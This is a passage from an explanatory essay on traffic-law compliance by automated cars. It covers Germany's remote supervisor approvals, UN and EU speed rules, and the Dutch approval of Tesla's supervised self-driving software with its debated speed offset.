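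The tenth principle may matter most for cars that learn by imitation. Under it, any human driving data used to judge a car's safety should come from unimpaired, undistracted people who "follow traffic rules". Government counts have typically found more than 40 percent of cars speeding on free-flowing roads with a 30 mph limit, but a company could not defend a car doing 34 mph by showing that it drives like the cars around it. The principle covers the evidence for a car's safety, but may not cover the recordings used to train its software. A network could still learn to speed from ordinary drivers, as long as its maker trained the habit out before the test.

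### Germany's technical supervisor

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas, provided they can obey traffic rules by themselves. If a car could continue only by breaking a rule, it must first stop in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a qualified person who monitors the car remotely and can approve the manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving.

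In the earlier example, a van is parked in the lane of a narrow street. If the centre line is broken, a driver may cross it after giving way to oncoming traffic. The German car can do the same without asking anyone for permission, because it isn't breaking a rule.

If the line is solid, the law forbids crossing it, and the car goes through these steps:

1. The software finds no lawful way past the van, so the car stops behind it with its hazard lights flashing.
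2. It proposes a path over the line and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it, such as camera images.
3. The supervisor checks that the data are good enough and that the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone, then approves or refuses it.
4. If the supervisor approves, the software drives the car around the van and returns to its lane.

The car also has to check for danger itself. If a cyclist appears after the supervisor has approved the manoeuvre, the car must not carry it out. An approval based on a picture even five seconds old can be out of date, since a cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 28 metres in that time.

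Waymo resolved a similar conflict over double yellow lines in software, as an engineer using ranked rules might. German law leaves that decision to a person who looks at the actual street. The statute does not seem to state explicitly that approval makes the crossing lawful, but the procedure would have little point if approval did not have that effect.

The procedure is for continuing a journey, and it would be useless if a child ran into the road. The law separately requires a system for avoiding accidents that puts human life first, so a car could presumably swerve over a solid line to miss the child without waiting for permission.

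Human approval takes time and staff. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's, met such an obstacle five times a day, and each approval took a minute. That would be 20,000 approvals a day, or 333 hours of work, which is about 42 eight-hour shifts. A company of that size can afford this. The delay may matter more, because a car waiting behind a van helps block the street, including for fire engines.

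The other risk is that a supervisor who approves hundreds of similar requests a day stops looking closely. A German supervisor could misread a picture, as Waymo's remote agent did with the school bus in Austin. But Waymo's agent only had to say what was in the picture, while the German supervisor knows that approving the request would let the car break a rule, and has a legal duty to judge whether it may.

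### What European rules require

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a type of vehicle. Many of the technical requirements come from regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. How strict those rules are about traffic law depends on whether a person or the car is driving.

When the software is driving, the rules resemble Germany's. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane until they signal a person to take over. It requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. The manufacturer must therefore design the system for each country's signs and speed limits, and can't blame a violation on the person in the seat.

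A person who supervises a driver-assistance system remains responsible for obeying signs. UN Regulation 171 covers these systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", according to the *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels. Under the regulation, the system is supposed to work out the speed limit and help the driver keep to it. Since July 2024, separate EU law has required every new car to have speed assistance that warns the driver or reduces power above the limit. Drivers can override it or switch it off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

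These rules make obeying the speed limit the default. People can still speed, but they have to choose to do so on each trip.

### The Dutch decision on Tesla

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to the Finnish regulator, Traficom (2026), existing rules allowed hands-off driving only on motorways. Tesla wanted it on all kinds of road, so RDW used an exemption for new technology, which requires the applicant to show that its system is at least as safe as one that meets the current requirements.

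RDW tested the software for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published that June, describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW compared Teslas using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, and required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

RDW had to defend this work because Tesla had also given it the company's own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW replied that it had checked the data and not relied on the manufacturer alone. But it made a more modest claim about the system over time, calling it "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April and "at least as safe as" them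 in June.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. That is only 600 kilometres per car. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths, on average, over 24 million kilometres. The report suggests that nothing went badly wrong at first, but the total distance is too short to show that the system is safer than a human driver.

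### Seventy-five in a fifty zone

Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that Tesla's European software lacks the driving profiles American owners can choose, such as "Mad Max", but has two other features that let the car exceed the speed limit. "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the traffic. Traficom says it operates when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate, and lists it among the features that depart from existing law. "Speed Offset" lets the driver set a margin above the detected limit. RDW warned that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so American crash figures are a poor guide to the European version's safety.

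The version RDW approved allowed an offset of up to 50 percent above the speed limit. A driver could let the car do 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street, where it would have more than twice the kinetic energy it has at the limit. Traficom noted that the car would not always drive at the maximum offset, and that in Finland it could not exceed the motorway maximum of 120 km/h.

Tesla told the regulators that the offset was needed because a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers were speeding, an argument Google also made in 2014. It also said that the software sometimes misreads the limit and would then drive too slowly. Misreading is a real problem, but the offset is a poor remedy. If the car reads 50 where the limit is 80, even a 50 percent offset gets it only to 75. If it reads 80 where the limit is 50, the same offset lets it do 120. A driver who notices that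 the car is too slow can already correct it by pressing the accelerator.

Other governments disagreed about how much this mattered. Estonia approved the system despite concerns about speeding because the driver stays responsible, the same answer NHTSA gave about Mad Max (Claims Journal). A spokesperson for Sweden's road administration expected the country's representative to vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject both speed functions.

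After talks with Tesla, Germany's transport ministry announced a compromise on 6 October. It would support approval with a maximum offset of 10 percent, and it conceded that small excesses can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population.

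On 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The offset now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Ten member states had approved the system by then, and ETSC expected that all member states might vote on 15 December (*Q&A*, 2026).

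The new maximum is 55 km/h in a 50 zone, which is still illegal, but regulators have examined and accepted the user setting that allows it. The setting also gives European drivers more control than American ones. Europeans must choose a number on every trip, while Americans pick a named profile without knowing its top speed, and the car remembers their choice.

### Deciding before or after release

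The most obvious drawback of deciding in advance is delay. For Tesla's system, the delay is hard to count as a serious harm, because RDW concluded only that the system was at least as safe as its rivals. Dutch drivers mainly waited longer for a convenience, although Traficom thinks the system could prevent a significant number of accidents.

Delay could do much more harm with driverless cars. Britain has about 130,000 reported road casualties a year. If driverless cars did 1 percent of the driving and cut casualties on those miles by 80 percent, roughly what Waymo reports for injury crashes in American cities, there would be about 1,000 fewer each year. Nobody knows whether they would do as well on British roads, or how soon companies could supply that many cars. But a government that waits for certainty should also consider the casualties that driverless cars might prevent in the meantime.

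The review itself costs little by comparison. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its work and balked at a bill of €365,000. Spread over the first 40,000 cars, that is about €9 each. The pressure is more worrying than the money, because an authority that depends on a company for data and fees may find it hard to refuse the company's requests.

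Correcting cars after release exposes other people to their faults in the meantime. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was in use for fifteen months before the recall, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses while its engineers worked on the fault. But this approach also lets regulators learn about problems that nobody would have thought to ask about. The Law Commissions foresaw that an automated car might block an ambulance, but their three questions would not have revealed that a feature meant to make way for buses was sending cars past children.

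Prior review did not catch every problem, either. RDW examined the speed offset for more than a year and approved it at 50 percent. Other governments and campaigners got it reduced seven months later, when the cars were already on the road. They succeeded because Tesla still needed those governments' votes. NHTSA has no such vote, and it has apparently reached no conclusion about Mad Max in more than a year.

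Parts of the European procedure are also closed to the public. Member states discuss and vote on the exemption behind closed doors, as ETSC complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, and RDW can't publish everything it learned because some of it is commercially sensitive. By contrast, anyone can read the seven conditions for Tesla's rolling stop in the American recall report.

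A mistake in approving a system in advance can also spread further. If the member states authorise Tesla's exemption, the European Commission must start adapting the general rules to match, and Traficom expects all manufacturers to be able to use the same technology about two years later. The 10 percent margin that Germany negotiated with one company could then become normal for every new car in Europe.
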